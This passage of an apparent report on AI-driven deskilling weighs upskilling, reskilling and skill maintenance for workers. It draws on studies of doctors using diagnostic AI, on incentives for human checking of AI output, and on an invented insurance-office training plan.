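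The reversal depends on workers knowing how much each job will teach them, which Acemoglu and Pischke consider hard to see from outside. The main model also covers only two periods and fixes pay by skill, though Singh and colleagues report that their main results held in a numerical check where firms could offer bonuses. A bigger limitation is the assumption that workers who are at least as good as the AI system keep their skill without practice, which leaves out the veteran adjuster and the experienced doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study. The model is therefore more useful for thinking about trainees and mid-level staff than about experts.

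### Choosing before anyone knows which jobs will remain

People have to choose what to learn before they know whether their job will last. In an invented example, an hour of reskilling is worth 60 to a worker if the job disappears and nothing if it stays. An hour of upskilling is worth 30 if the job stays and nothing if it disappears. If the chance of losing the job is p, reskilling is worth 60 × p on average and upskilling 30 × (1 − p). These are equal when p is one third, so the worker should prefer reskilling if the risk is higher than that.

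General skills are arguably a kind of insurance against losing a job. Suppose an hour spent learning to write clearly or read contracts is worth 25 whether or not the job survives. It is then the best choice when the risk of losing the job is between about 17% and 42%. Upskilling is better below that range, and reskilling is better above it. General skills therefore help most when the worker doesn't know whether the job will survive. They help less if the worker is an intake clerk whose job is almost certain to go, because an employer hiring a payroll administrator wants someone who can run a payroll.

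Skill maintenance is a poor choice for the worker. An hour of practice without AI might be worth 20 if the job stays and nothing otherwise, so upskilling is always better. That hour may be worth more to the employer, who pays for the wrong decisions that an out-of-practice adjuster fails to catch.

The employer and the worker disagree most about reskilling. When the job has a one-half chance of disappearing, an hour of reskilling is worth 30 to the worker and an hour of upskilling is worth 15. The employer gains nothing from reskilling at any level of risk unless it has a vacancy in the new occupation, because the worker doesn't use the new skill if the job stays and uses it elsewhere if the job disappears.

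The worker also has to guess the risk of automation, while the employer often knows more because it decides which systems to buy. A company that planned to automate intake in two years would have a reason not to tell its clerks, because they would want to spend their learning hours on reskilling and some would leave before the new system was ready.

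## Which skills are worth maintaining

Practicing a skill without AI takes hours that could go to upskilling or reskilling, so there has to be a reason to do it. Whether there is one depends on what the skill is for, and often there isn't. Engineers gave up the slide rule when calculators arrived, and few miss it. In Substrate's *On deskilling, mis-skilling, and never-skilling* (2026), the writer Doug Belshaw points out that people tend to call such a loss "unlearning" when they approve of it and "deskilling" when they don't. He would reserve "unlearning" for choosing to give up a skill that no longer has any value to its owner.

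### Taking over and checking

The most obvious reason to keep a skill is that the machine may fail. How much this matters depends on whether people can stop when it does. A taxi driver whose phone dies can pull over and ask for directions, but a pilot whose computer fails has to keep flying. The Boeing 747 pilots in the simulator study were out of practice at navigating without a navigation computer.

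People may also need to keep a skill so they can check what the machine produces, though they rarely need all of it. A shopkeeper who knows that 19 items at $5 cost a little under $100 will notice when the calculator shows $950, and that takes only rough mental arithmetic. Checking a diagnosis takes far more skill, because a wrong diagnosis can look as plausible as a right one.

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why monitoring a computer-controlled industrial plant and stepping in when something goes wrong are both harder than they look. Operators who only watch get out of practice, but they have to take over when the plant is behaving strangely, which calls for more skill than usual. They also lose track of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for it, but someone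 who takes over in an emergency has no time for that.

Monitoring automation is also difficult. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can signal problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. And if the plant installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is poorly placed to judge those decisions.

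Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training. Singh and colleagues express a version of this as a formula. To keep their skill level, workers must stay involved in at least this share of the work:

γ ÷ (φ × π + γ)

Here π is how often the AI fails, γ is how fast idle workers lose skill and φ is how fast involved workers learn. If γ and φ are equal, the share is 77% when the AI fails 30% of the time and 91% when it fails 10% of the time. *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) applies the formula to rough figures for particular occupations and gets 75% for software development and 92% for radiology, which would leave a hospital with very little benefit from its AI.

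The result depends on the assumption that people learn only when the AI fails. But an adjuster who decides claims with the drafts hidden also learns from ordinary claims. Singh and colleagues also consider versions in which some learning happens regardless of failures. In those versions, the necessary share levels off below 100% however good the AI gets. So better AI removes natural practice, but employers can replace it with deliberate practice at a limited cost.

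Bainbridge's argument also applies less well to jobs where people have time to think. She was writing mostly about processes that keep running while the operator decides what to do, and she concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. An insurance adjuster with an unusual claim can usually take an afternoon to look up the rules and ask a colleague.

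### Reasons that don't depend on failure

Some skills are the basis for learning others. When schools adopted calculators in the 1970s, critics predicted lasting damage. According to Work Shift, research generally found that pupils with sustained access to calculators used a wider range of approaches to problems, but that mental arithmetic suffered when calculators came before the basics. This is a strong reason to teach arithmetic, though a weaker reason to keep practising it. An accountant who learned long division at school can probably forget it now without losing the skills they built on it.

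A skill can also help a worker negotiate pay or change employers, but only if it is scarce and in demand. The veteran adjuster at the invented insurance company can move to a rival as long as insurers want people who can settle a claim alone. The London taxi driver's memory of the streets no longer gives much protection.

Future generations may need a skill even if nobody working today would miss it. Bainbridge reported a worry that the first automated plants depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later operators could not be expected to have. Writing everything down doesn't solve this if, as she thought, people understand and remember little of what they learn in a classroom without practice. Experts are also needed to build and test AI systems. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, trained a system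 on 7,335 pictures of the ear that two specialists had each diagnosed independently. If ear specialists stopped diagnosing, it would be hard to build a successor or to judge its quality. Only some specialists need to keep the skill for this purpose, but no single hospital has much reason to pay for them.

Finally, people enjoy being good at things. They still study chess, though computers have beaten the best players for about twenty years. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the plant to manual. She thought one of the worst kinds of job was one that is very boring and very responsible but gives no chance to acquire the skills it calls for. Bored people take more sick leave and quit, so employers have some reason to care about mastery. But this doesn't show which skill to keep, because an adjuster might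 get the same satisfaction from learning something new.

### Why better AI makes vigilance more expensive

People who check AI's work need the motivation to look for errors as well as the skill to spot them. Hamsa Bastani, one of the researchers behind the Turkish school experiment, and her Wharton colleague Gérard Cachon argue that motivating people to check costs more as AI improves. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

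Suppose an adjuster would check a draft properly for an extra $1, and a proper check finds any mistake. The company can't see how hard the adjuster looked, so it pays a bonus for every claim that turns out to be right. If one draft in ten is wrong, checking raises the chance of the bonus by ten percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least $10. If one draft in a hundred is wrong, it has to be $100, and if one in a thousand is wrong, $1,000. The company would pay this on nearly every claim, because even an adjuster who signs without looking is nearly always right.

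Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if pay depends only on whether the finished work is right, the pay needed to keep people checking grows without limit as the AI's errors disappear. Pay rules more complicated than simple bonuses can slow this growth but not stop it.

According to Wharton's research summary *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational firm might delay better AI, choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert, or leave the AI unchecked and accept occasional failures. The summary suggests it would be better to use AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know which tasks to check.

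Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. If the company puts a mistake into 2% of drafts and pays $50 for each one the adjuster catches, checking is worth $1 a claim to the adjuster no matter how rare real mistakes become. Bainbridge had warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate because operators would stop trusting it. An adjuster who knows about the planted errors might also start rejecting good drafts, so the company would have to count those rejections too.

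The paradox applies to fewer cases than it seems to. Many professionals check carefully because they would be ashamed to sign a bad decision, although according to the Wharton summary, professional norms may not be enough. A company that keeps the AI's drafts could also pay only for proven corrections. If about one claim in a thousand contains a mistake, a $1,000 bonus for each correction would average about $1 a claim. Such rare bonuses may not keep anyone alert, though, and some mistakes take years to discover.

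### The case for letting skills go

There is a serious argument that people should stop checking AI's work in many cases, which would make it a waste to maintain the skill of checking. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that AI alone may soon give better care than doctors who use AI, at least for diagnosis and other mental work. They expect AI to be ready to do some medical tasks alone by 2030.

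*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* relies mainly on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better on its own, the person or the AI. The combination did 0.46 better than people alone where people were better than the AI, and 0.54 worse than the AI alone where the AI was better.

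In a study of ear pictures, the AI alone got 95.0% of the main diagnoses right. Three professors got 78.7% right without it and 89.7% with it. Five senior residents were less accurate than the professors without the AI but reached 93.8% with it, probably because they deferred to it more. When the AI disagreed with their first diagnosis, the residents accepted its answer 84% of the time, compared with 66% for the professors. The 13 doctors in the study rejected the AI's answer in 104 cases and were right in only 33 of them.

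Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists two reasons that Emanuel and his co-authors give for such results. People, especially experts, tend to distrust an algorithm even when they know it is more accurate, and they lose skill as they use the algorithm. Chess followed a similar course. Human-computer teams were ahead for some years, but computers alone had overtaken them by 2017.

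If this is right, practice is hard to justify. An adjuster who practises five hours a week to keep up with a system that does the work better could instead spend those hours learning to handle disputes with builders or training for another job. The practice might also do harm by making the adjuster confident enough to overrule the system's good drafts.

Skilled checkers also fail when the AI is bad. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose accuracy fell in steps from 90% to zero. The physicians' own accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% mentioned unprompted that the system had got worse, and 37.5% did when asked. Forming their own view before seeing the AI's answer didn't help. In the last stage, physicians who did this scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the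 AI's answer first. It was a laboratory task, and over a third of the participants were still in training, but the result casts doubt on human sign-off as a safeguard.

### How far that case goes

The evidence comes mostly from tasks that favour the AI. Yi and colleagues left out every picture on which their two specialists disagreed, which removed the hardest cases, and gave the doctors a minute per picture with no patient to question. Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of the medical evidence comes from simulated cases. One of the four runs an AI health company, and another has invested in it and in OpenAI. The American Medical Association, which insists that doctors stay involved, has an interest too. Its chief executive, John Whyte, asked in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) whether people with chest pain want an AI to treat them. They may well not,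 which is a reason to keep doctors in the room, but it doesn't show that doctors should check the diagnosis.

How people and AI combine their judgements also matters. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of online participants and a language model to the same questions, on subjects from general knowledge to spotting deception. On 8.9% of the questions, the model was wrong and the people were right. Perfect judgement about whom to trust would therefore have raised accuracy by almost nine percentage points from the model's 68.9%. Sending questions to people when the model was unsure added only 0.4 points, because the model was often confident when it was wrong. The participants were not experts, so the result is weak evidence of what specialists would add.

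Other studies found larger benefits from similar methods. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that dividing fact-checking between people and AI according to the AI's confidence was more accurate than either alone. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that people and AI who judged cases independently did better than people who took the AI's advice, unless the people were no better than chance. The apparent conflict with the heart-sound trial may arise because physicians there still saw the AI's answer before making a final decision.

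The figures on combining people and AI also show that the result depends on which is better at the task. If a hospital lets its doctors' skills decline, having them check the AI does harm on more tasks, and the hospital can then cite that harm as a reason to stop checking. Emanuel and colleagues may be right that medicine is heading this way, but deskilling results partly from how hospitals introduce AI, so it can't be treated only as a fact about doctors.

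Experiments on checking compare people and AI while the AI is running, so they don't test whether anyone should be able to take over from it. A hospital could let an AI decide routine cases alone and still have doctors practise on old cases, where a wrong answer harms nobody.

### An invented fallback calculation

Suppose the insurer handles 10,000 claims a year, and 2% of them need a skilled person because the system's draft is wrong. If an adjuster avoids a $3,000 loss on each of those 200 claims, the skill is worth $600,000 a year, which is 20 times the $30,000 cost of regular practice without the system.

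A better system cuts the share of claims in which the skill matters from 2% to 0.05%, or five a year. The skill then saves $15,000 a year, half of what the practice costs. The savings would equal the cost at 0.1%, or ten claims a year.

Suppose the system has a one-in-twenty chance each year of going down for a month. About 800 claims would arrive in that time, and practised staff would save an average of $1,000 on each compared with staff who have forgotten how to settle them, for a total of $800,000. A one-in-twenty chance of saving that much is worth $40,000 a year.

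| Situation | Yearly benefit of the skill | Cost of practice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of claims need a skilled person | $600,000 | $30,000 | +$570,000 |
| 0.05% of claims | $15,000 | $30,000 | −$15,000 |
| 0.05% of claims, plus the possible outage | $55,000 | $30,000 | +$25,000 |

With the better system, practice is worthwhile if the insurer expects such an outage more often than about once in 53 years. Nobody can estimate this risk accurately, so the decision is largely a guess. The insurer might also cover an outage more cheaply, for example with a second system from another supplier, if one fault can't stop both. Hiring temporary adjusters would work only if rival insurers had kept theirs in practice and weren't having the same outage.

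The calculation assumes that adjusters catch every bad draft and never spoil a good one. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. If the adjusters also wrongly overrule 1% of good drafts, at a cost of $500 each, the insurer loses about $50,000 a year. That hardly matters when they are saving $600,000, but it is more than three times the $15,000 they save with the better system. With that system, the insurer should stop having them check every draft. It should still pay for practice, which is worth $40,000 a year for outages alone.

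### Who should decide

An employer will count its own losses, which may not be the ones that matter most. An insurer loses $3,000 when a bad draft overpays a claim, but when a draft wrongly refuses one, the customer loses the $3,000 and may never complain. The skill that would have prevented the refusal is therefore worth almost nothing in the insurer's accounts. A manager who expects to leave after three years, like the one in Caosun and Aral's model, has about a one-in-seven chance of being there for the outage and saves $90,000 by cancelling the practice.

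Workers know best whether they enjoy a skill or want it for their next job. Belshaw interprets Braverman's complaint about deskilling as being about who decides, and an adjuster who is glad to stop adding up repair bills is in a different position from one whose targets leave no time to do it by hand. But people can choose badly, because a rarely used skill seems worthless until they need it. A surgeon's consent to losing a skill also isn't enough, because the loss affects patients too.

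Professions can judge which skills other skills depend on, and they can spread the cost of preserving knowledge across employers. They also benefit from keeping their work scarce, which is a reason to ask for evidence when they insist that a human must check everything.

When a failure could kill people, those at risk have the strongest claim to decide which skills are maintained, but they are the least able to see whether anyone has kept them, which is one argument for licensing rules. Bauer examines a legal alternative, in which firms promise to compensate clients if something goes wrong. A firm whose staff can still catch the AI's mistakes would pay out less often, so it could afford to promise more, and clients could treat the promise as evidence of skill. Clients often can't prove who was at fault, so the promised sum would have to exceed the loss, and courts, particularly in the United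 States, may refuse to enforce that. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, also points out that liability can at best show whether a firm has kept a skill, and the firm still has to pay for the practice that maintains it.

Any of these groups would decide better if it had a record of each time a person overruled the AI and who turned out to be right. The ear study had such a record because the researchers already knew the answers. An insurer would have to follow its claims for a year or two to find out who was right.

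## How employers can combine the three goals

Employers can often serve two goals at once by redesigning work that has to happen anyway. For example, an insurer can have its adjuster write down a decision before seeing the AI system's draft. This gives the adjuster practice in deciding claims and gives the insurer a record of when the adjuster disagrees with the system. Researchers have tested a few such designs, but many of those that companies use have never been tested in a trial.

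### Where the saved time goes

In principle, AI can free up time for learning. According to the consulting firm BCG (2026), 42% of office staff who have no managerial duties and use AI regularly say it saves them at least a full workday a week. Two thirds get little or no guidance on what to do with the time, and more than half don't spend it on strategic work. The figures appear to come from the survey behind BCG's *AI at Work* (2026), which covers 8,989 regular users. The time savings are people's own estimates, and occasional users presumably save much less.

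Formal training is common but uneven. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, about two thirds of EU firms with ten or more staff provided some in 2020, large firms more often than small ones. OECD surveys have repeatedly found that adults with weak literacy and numeracy train far less than adults with strong skills. Employers therefore tend to miss the people who would find it hardest to change jobs. AI training has similar gaps. AI Native Landscape, a website that summarises an earlier BCG survey, reports that only 36% of employees felt adequately trained, and that 78% of managers but 51% of frontline workers used AI.

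Few employers have a plan for skill loss. In a separate study, BCG surveyed 70 senior executives and interviewed about a dozen more. Half of those surveyed said they already saw deskilling in their organisations, but only one in ten had a company-wide strategy or targeted measures against it, and a third had never explicitly discussed it. These are the impressions of a small group, and BCG sells advice on the problem.

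### What an employer can choose from

The table lists the main instruments. Several of them also protect trainees from never-skilling.

| Instrument | Goals it can serve | Cost in output | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's | Maintenance, trainees' learning | About a minute a case in one trial | Trials of accuracy, not of later skill |
| Separate judgements, with a second person for disagreements | Maintenance, upskilling | Most of the time the tool would save, plus the second person's time | Calculations from existing data |
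| Tools that give hints or feedback | Upskilling, trainees' learning | Somewhat slower answers | Trials, mostly on school exercises |
| Periods or cases without AI | Maintenance | The tool's contribution in those hours | Recommended |
| Access to AI after a minimum number of unaided cases | Trainees' learning | Lower output for weeks or months | Recommended |
| Paired junior and senior work | Upskilling, trainees' learning | The senior's time | Mostly recommended |
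| Rotation between jobs | Reskilling, maintenance | Slower work after each move | Recommended |
| Redeployment with paid training | Reskilling | All output during training hours | Company cases |

### Deciding before the AI answers

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested whether it matters when doctors consult AI. They had 70 American doctors diagnose written cases, based on real patients, with a customised version of GPT-4. One group could use it from the start. The other group answered first, using ordinary reference works, then pasted in their answers and got a comparison of their opinion with the model's.

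The doctors who answered first scored 75% before they saw the AI's opinion and 82% after revising their answers. Those who had the AI from the start scored 85%, but the three-point difference between the groups' final scores could easily be chance. They did score significantly higher, by about nine points, on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. Answering first took 688 seconds a case, compared with 631 for starting with the AI. That difference could also be chance, but it grew to 92 seconds, or about 15%, when the researchers left out six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions.

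The trial doesn't show that deciding first preserves skill, because nobody tested the doctors without AI some months later. Deciding first probably helps, since the doctors had to work out every case themselves. The 75% is also useful because it measures their unaided performance without a separate test.

Six of the 43 doctors in the trial's answer-first group didn't follow the procedure, and staff with a queue of cases would be more tempted to skip it. The transcripts also suggested that the AI leaned towards the doctor's answer when it received that answer together with the case, despite instructions to analyse the case independently. An insurer could avoid both problems by having the system produce its draft first and hide it until the adjuster has entered a decision.

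### Separate judgements

*Beyond AI advice* proposes a stricter procedure, in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. Their decision stands if they agree, and a second person breaks the tie if they don't. Using ten existing datasets with over 41,000 judgements on matters such as skin cancer and faked videos, the researchers calculated that this procedure would have been 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice.

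The gain comes from how disagreements with the AI were resolved. When the AI was right, people who received its answer as advice switched to it only 34% of the time, while tie-breakers sided with it 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the advised people rejected its answer more often, 80% of the time compared with 47% for tie-breakers. The tie-breaker procedure did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. It would suit an insurer less well if wrong drafts were rare but very expensive.

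On average, about a third of cases (range 22% to 49%) needed a tie-breaker. The researchers suggest giving this role to senior staff. That would combine the goals, because juniors would practice unaided on every case and seniors would get the contested ones. When a strong performer broke the ties, the weakest third of people gained 17 points over working with AI advice. Juniors would learn little from the practice unless they heard why the senior disagreed.

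The accuracy argument for the procedure weakens as AI improves. If each person is right 80% of the time and people and AI make mistakes independently, the procedure gets about 89% of cases right with an AI that is right 77% of the time. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, it gets 94.4% right, slightly less than the AI alone. The procedure and the AI alone are equally accurate when the AI is right about 94% of the time. Above that level, an employer would pay for two human opinions mainly to keep its people skilled, and it would be cheaper to do so on a sample of cases.

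### Hints, feedback and pay

Tools can also leave some of the thinking to the user, like the maths tutor in the Turkish school, which gave hints and avoided most of the harm to pupils' exam results. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), some people got an AI's explanation without its recommendation, so they had to draw the conclusion themselves. They learned more than twice as much, on the study's scale, as people who got minimal feedback on their own decisions. People who decided first and then read an explanation learned about as much as the first group. A second experiment with 270 people had the same results.

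Withholding answers has drawbacks at work, though, where somebody is usually waiting for one. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that withholding them can discourage weaker learners and that people find ways around the restriction. They therefore tried leaving the answers available. In their experiment, 704 people practised fractions and then took a test without AI. Most practised with an assistant that explained how to approach a problem and gave the full answer only on request.

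Some participants also got feedback between problems on how much help they had asked for and what that meant for their learning, with a prompt to check their understanding. Compared with participants who got no feedback, their odds of requesting a full answer were 53% lower and their odds of solving a test problem were 51% higher. If people without feedback had asked for the answer half the time and solved half the test problems, people with feedback would have asked about 32% of the time and solved about 60%. This feedback is the best-supported way to reduce skill loss without restricting the tool, and it costs almost nothing. But the experiment was short and tested school arithmetic, and an adjuster who sees the same reminder every day for a year may stop reading it.

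Incentives to ask for less help are less reliable. Maier and colleagues also offered some participants ten points for a correct answer with no help or only general guidance, and one point if they had requested the full solution. They found no evidence that this changed how much people relied on the assistant or how well they did on the test. In the logic-puzzle experiment, Wu and colleagues deducted points for each request. People made 3.3 requests on average when the deduction was large and 6.7 when it was small, but the difference was only weakly significant. How often people asked did not predict how much they improved, so limiting requests may matter less than having people try first.

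*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) suggests that the details of a pay scheme matter. In an image-classification experiment with 180 people, an adaptive pay rule reduced over-reliance on AI and improved results, but people gamed a fixed rule.

### Practices without a trial behind them

Singh and colleagues cite a 2026 proposal by Keren and colleagues that includes AI-free settings, a minimum number of unaided cases before a worker gets access to AI, and staged access. After the Polish colonoscopy study, Omer Ahmad of University College London recommended regular practice without AI, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. He also called for crossover studies comparing the same doctors with and without AI.

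Some companies already set aside AI-free time. One large Indian bank holds a session on the first Friday of each month, with case discussions, design exercises and briefings, and an American telecommunications company is introducing a yearly three-day contest without AI, according to BCG. These events probably help general reasoning somewhat, but they are a weak way to maintain job skills, because people keep the particular skills they practise. The bank's loan officers, for example, would benefit more from spending an hour deciding real loan applications without AI.

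A study of Norwegian doctors provides some evidence on how much time experts need to spend working without AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had an AI tool, while they used it and after they lost it. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of patients before they had the tool and 27.2% after they lost it. After adjustment for differences between patients, the seven inexperienced doctors found such polyps in more patients while they had the tool, but returned to their starting level without it.

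The experienced doctors' result is precise enough to make a fall as large as the Polish one unlikely, though the Polish study counted adenomas. A few months of AI use may therefore do little damage. But the experienced doctors had used AI for only about 180 examinations each, there was no comparison group, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The study also doesn't show what several years of AI use would do, and it gives employers little reason to expect beginners to learn from a tool that points at the answer.

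Delaying access to AI is easier to justify for beginners. At Shell, junior staff must define a problem, test their assumptions and produce a first analysis before they use AI to refine it. BCG reports that they ask better questions, reason more clearly and progress faster towards independent work, but it gives no figures and mentions no comparison with juniors who had AI from the start.

Pairing can serve different purposes depending on who is in the pair. Teams at Salesforce, an American software company, spread AI skills by putting confident users beside colleagues who are less comfortable with the tools. An experienced insurance adjuster who sits with a trainee passes on knowledge of claims. This could help where mentoring and knowledge sharing are declining, as a third of the executives BCG surveyed said they were. Pairing may not always help, since a fixed procedure for using AI in pairs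 was associated with worse documents in the retail experiment by Farach and colleagues.

Job rotation could in theory both reskill employees and maintain the skills they already have. A handler who spends one month a year with the building inspectors learns part of another job, and whoever fills in on bicycle claims gets back into practice. However, work is slow for some weeks after each move, and a month may be too short to learn anything an outside employer would value.

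### Hybrid intelligence

Rafner, Dellermann and colleagues (2021), in *Deskilling, Upskilling, and Reskilling*, propose designing AI systems so that people keep learning. In this approach, which they call hybrid intelligence, a person and an AI should achieve more together than either could alone and improve by working together. They discuss skill loss in individuals, organisations and society, and compare four ways of combining people and AI. They consider hybrid intelligence particularly suitable for protecting experts because its designers can plan for the risk of deskilling from the start.

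The proposal has since become more practical. Aarhus University's *The hybrid intelligence systems development guide* gives companies three tasks: to automate without deskilling, to automate without "value erosion", and to involve employees in the design. In *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, an article in Communications of the ACM, Janet Rafner and her colleague Jacob Sherson say that organisations should track human as well as technical capacity, much as companies track carbon emissions alongside profits. Their measures include psychological safety and employees' confidence in using AI.

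Tracking people's capacity is a good idea, but their confidence is a poor measure of it. The Turkish pupils, for example, overestimated how much they had learned. A short test with the system off would be more informative.

The proposal is an argument about design, and its claim to protect skills still needs a trial. Ehsan and colleagues added a display of coworkers' past decisions to a planning tool for radiation treatment, which gives some idea of what the proposal might look like, but nobody tested whether the display maintained staff's skills. Vaccaro and colleagues' review also showed that people and AI don't do better together by default.

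### Companies that moved people and companies that let them go

Work design can help only people who still have work. An employer can offer people whose tasks disappear another job with paid training, or dismiss them. Large companies have usually done some of both.

Salesforce says it redeployed some of the customer-support staff it no longer needed. In September 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said the company had cut support staff from about 9,000 to about 5,000 because AI agents now handled much of the work. Salesforce said it had moved hundreds of them into sales, professional services and "customer success" (helping clients use the product), and had stopped replacing support engineers who left. If "hundreds" means fewer than a thousand, redeployment accounts for less than a quarter of the reduction. The new jobs are similar to the old ones, which keeps retraining costs low. Salesforce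 sells the AI agents, so it had a commercial reason to publicise how much work they do.

Ingka, the company that runs most IKEA stores, told Reuters in 2023 that it had trained 8,500 call-centre workers as interior design advisers since 2021, while a chatbot took over almost half of customers' enquiries. Redeployment on this scale was possible because Ingka wanted to sell more design advice by phone and video, and the workers already knew the products and how to talk to customers.

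In September 2025 Julie Sweet, chief executive of Accenture, a consulting firm with almost 780,000 employees, told investors that upskilling was its main strategy, but that it was quickly letting people go where reskilling was "not a viable path" to the skills it needed. The firm said it had trained more than 550,000 staff in the basics of generative AI. Its workforce shrank by roughly 12,000 in the three months to August, though that includes people who left by choice.

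Sweet said Accenture had judged from experience that some people would not learn the new work in a reasonable time. That may be right, but outsiders can't check it. Employers also have an incentive to give up on retraining early, because they pay for the training while the worker bears most of the cost of a dismissal. A trial course with a test at the end would be a fairer basis for the decision than a manager's forecast.

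A collective agreement can give workers some say before an employer decides on new technology. In 2023 the Culinary Workers Union in Las Vegas negotiated five-year contracts with MGM Resorts, Caesars and Wynn, covering tens of thousands of hotel and casino staff. The union says the contracts guarantee up to six months' notice of new technology that would affect jobs, require training, and provide severance pay and health cover for people who lose their jobs to it.

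The notice may be the most valuable part, because a company has reason to keep its automation plans quiet. With six months' warning, a clerk could start a course while still earning a wage. Notice and training help with reskilling and upskilling, but the terms the union publicised don't cover maintaining a skill that a machine has taken over. A union could bargain for that, for instance by seeking a guaranteed number of paid hours of work each month without the system.

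### A year in the claims office

The invented insurer can now plan a year for its four people. Suppose each works 40 hours a week for 46 weeks, or 1,840 hours, and the company has a vacancy for a damage inspector, who visits homes to record fire or flood damage.

The veteran adjuster spends two hours a week deciding randomly chosen claims before seeing the drafts. Random choice keeps the adjuster from practising on only one kind of claim. The adjuster also spends an hour a week with the handler and another with the trainee, discussing cases they disagreed on.

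The handler decides complex claims without the draft for two hours a week, which serves both upskilling and skill maintenance. The trainee decides simple claims without the draft for ten hours a week in the first half of the year and five in the second. The trainee gets drafts for one type of claim at a time, after deciding 150 claims of that type unaided. The rest of the time, the trainee phones claimants and collects documents. All three also attend two three-hour sessions on the system's current mistakes.

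The clerk trains for the inspector's job. Each week the clerk spends eight hours on a course about building damage and four on visits with an experienced inspector, at full pay. For the rest of the week the clerk handles the forms that the system can't read. The inspector's job suits the clerk fairly well because it uses knowledge of claims and includes physical visits that AI can't easily take over.

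| Person | Deciding without the draft | Learning with or teaching a colleague | Courses and tool sessions | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veteran adjuster | 92 | 92 | 6 | 190 |
| Handler | 92 | 46 | 6 | 144 |
| Trainee | 345 | 46 | 6 | 397 |
| Clerk | 0 | 184 | 368 | 552 |
| All four | 529 | 368 | 386 | 1,283 |

The plan takes about 17% of the four people's time, and the clerk accounts for 43% of that. The veteran settles six claims an hour with the system and four without it, so two hours of practice without the system reduce weekly output by only four claims, while two hours of teaching reduce it by 12. The veteran still settles 224 claims in a normal week, compared with 160 before the system arrived.

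At the start and end of the year, the adjuster, the handler and the trainee use some of their practice hours to settle a batch of old claims with the system off. The company knows how those claims turned out, so it can score their decisions. One person's results will be noisy, but a steep fall in the veteran's accuracy would be a reason to add practice hours, and a trainee who has barely improved may need more of the veteran's time rather than more cases.

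The plan still gives up reskilling for everyone except the clerk. This is especially risky for the handler, because the next version of the system may draft complex claims too. Two hours a week on a course could reduce the risk, but the insurer would be paying to prepare the handler for a job elsewhere. The veteran gets almost no upskilling, and two hours of random claims a week will include very few rare ones.

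The clerk can stay only because there is a vacancy. If the office had three intake clerks, two would need jobs elsewhere, and the insurer would have little reason to pay for their courses unless a contract required it. Training three people would also take three hours of the veteran's week, so the insurer might reasonably hire only one trainee.

The plan would be hardest to follow after a storm. When claims double, a manager will be tempted to cancel practice first, because the harm from skipping it won't be visible that week. The insurer could set practice hours as yearly totals, which managers may postpone but not cancel. The trainee's hours could resume first, since the trainee has no earlier skill to fall back on.

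## How training institutions and governments can combine the three goals

The insurer's plan leaves out training that would mainly help its staff in other jobs, such as a course that prepares the handler for another occupation. Colleges, public programmes and licensing bodies have more reason to provide it, but most serve only one of the three goals.

### Institutions with one goal each

Colleges and public retraining programmes mostly reskill people, through courses that last some months and end in a certificate. The public programmes usually step in after a job has gone. The intake clerk could get help once out of work, while the handler, whose job still exists but keeps changing, mostly could not. *Retraining Workers for the Age of AI* (Frueh, 2025) reports that Rachel Lipson calls jobs like the handler's "retooled" and thinks they may matter most for workforce policy.

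Colleges could serve people in such jobs without much new equipment. Nursing colleges already have simulated wards, and courses for claims handlers have old cases with known outcomes. Former students could come back for a few evenings a year to practise without AI and take a test. A college could build one test for thirty small insurers, which would each struggle to build a good one for three adjusters. Lipson also wants colleges to keep courses going in older trades whose workers are retiring, such as making tools and dies for factories, since practice can't preserve a trade without people to teach it.

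Employers' courses mostly serve upskilling, and they rarely help anyone change jobs because other employers don't know what the certificate is worth. An exam run by an outside body would solve this, as it does for German apprentices. But employers have a reason to resist such exams, since they make staff easier to poach.

Licensing bodies are supposed to make sure that people stay competent, but many measure attendance instead. Most American states require doctors to complete a set number of hours of continuing education, and British doctors renew their licence every five years on the basis of yearly appraisals. Both systems promote upskilling by encouraging doctors to keep up with new knowledge, but neither tests what doctors can do without AI. Resuscitation certificates are a better model because hospital staff typically have to show on a dummy every two years that they can still resuscitate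 someone.

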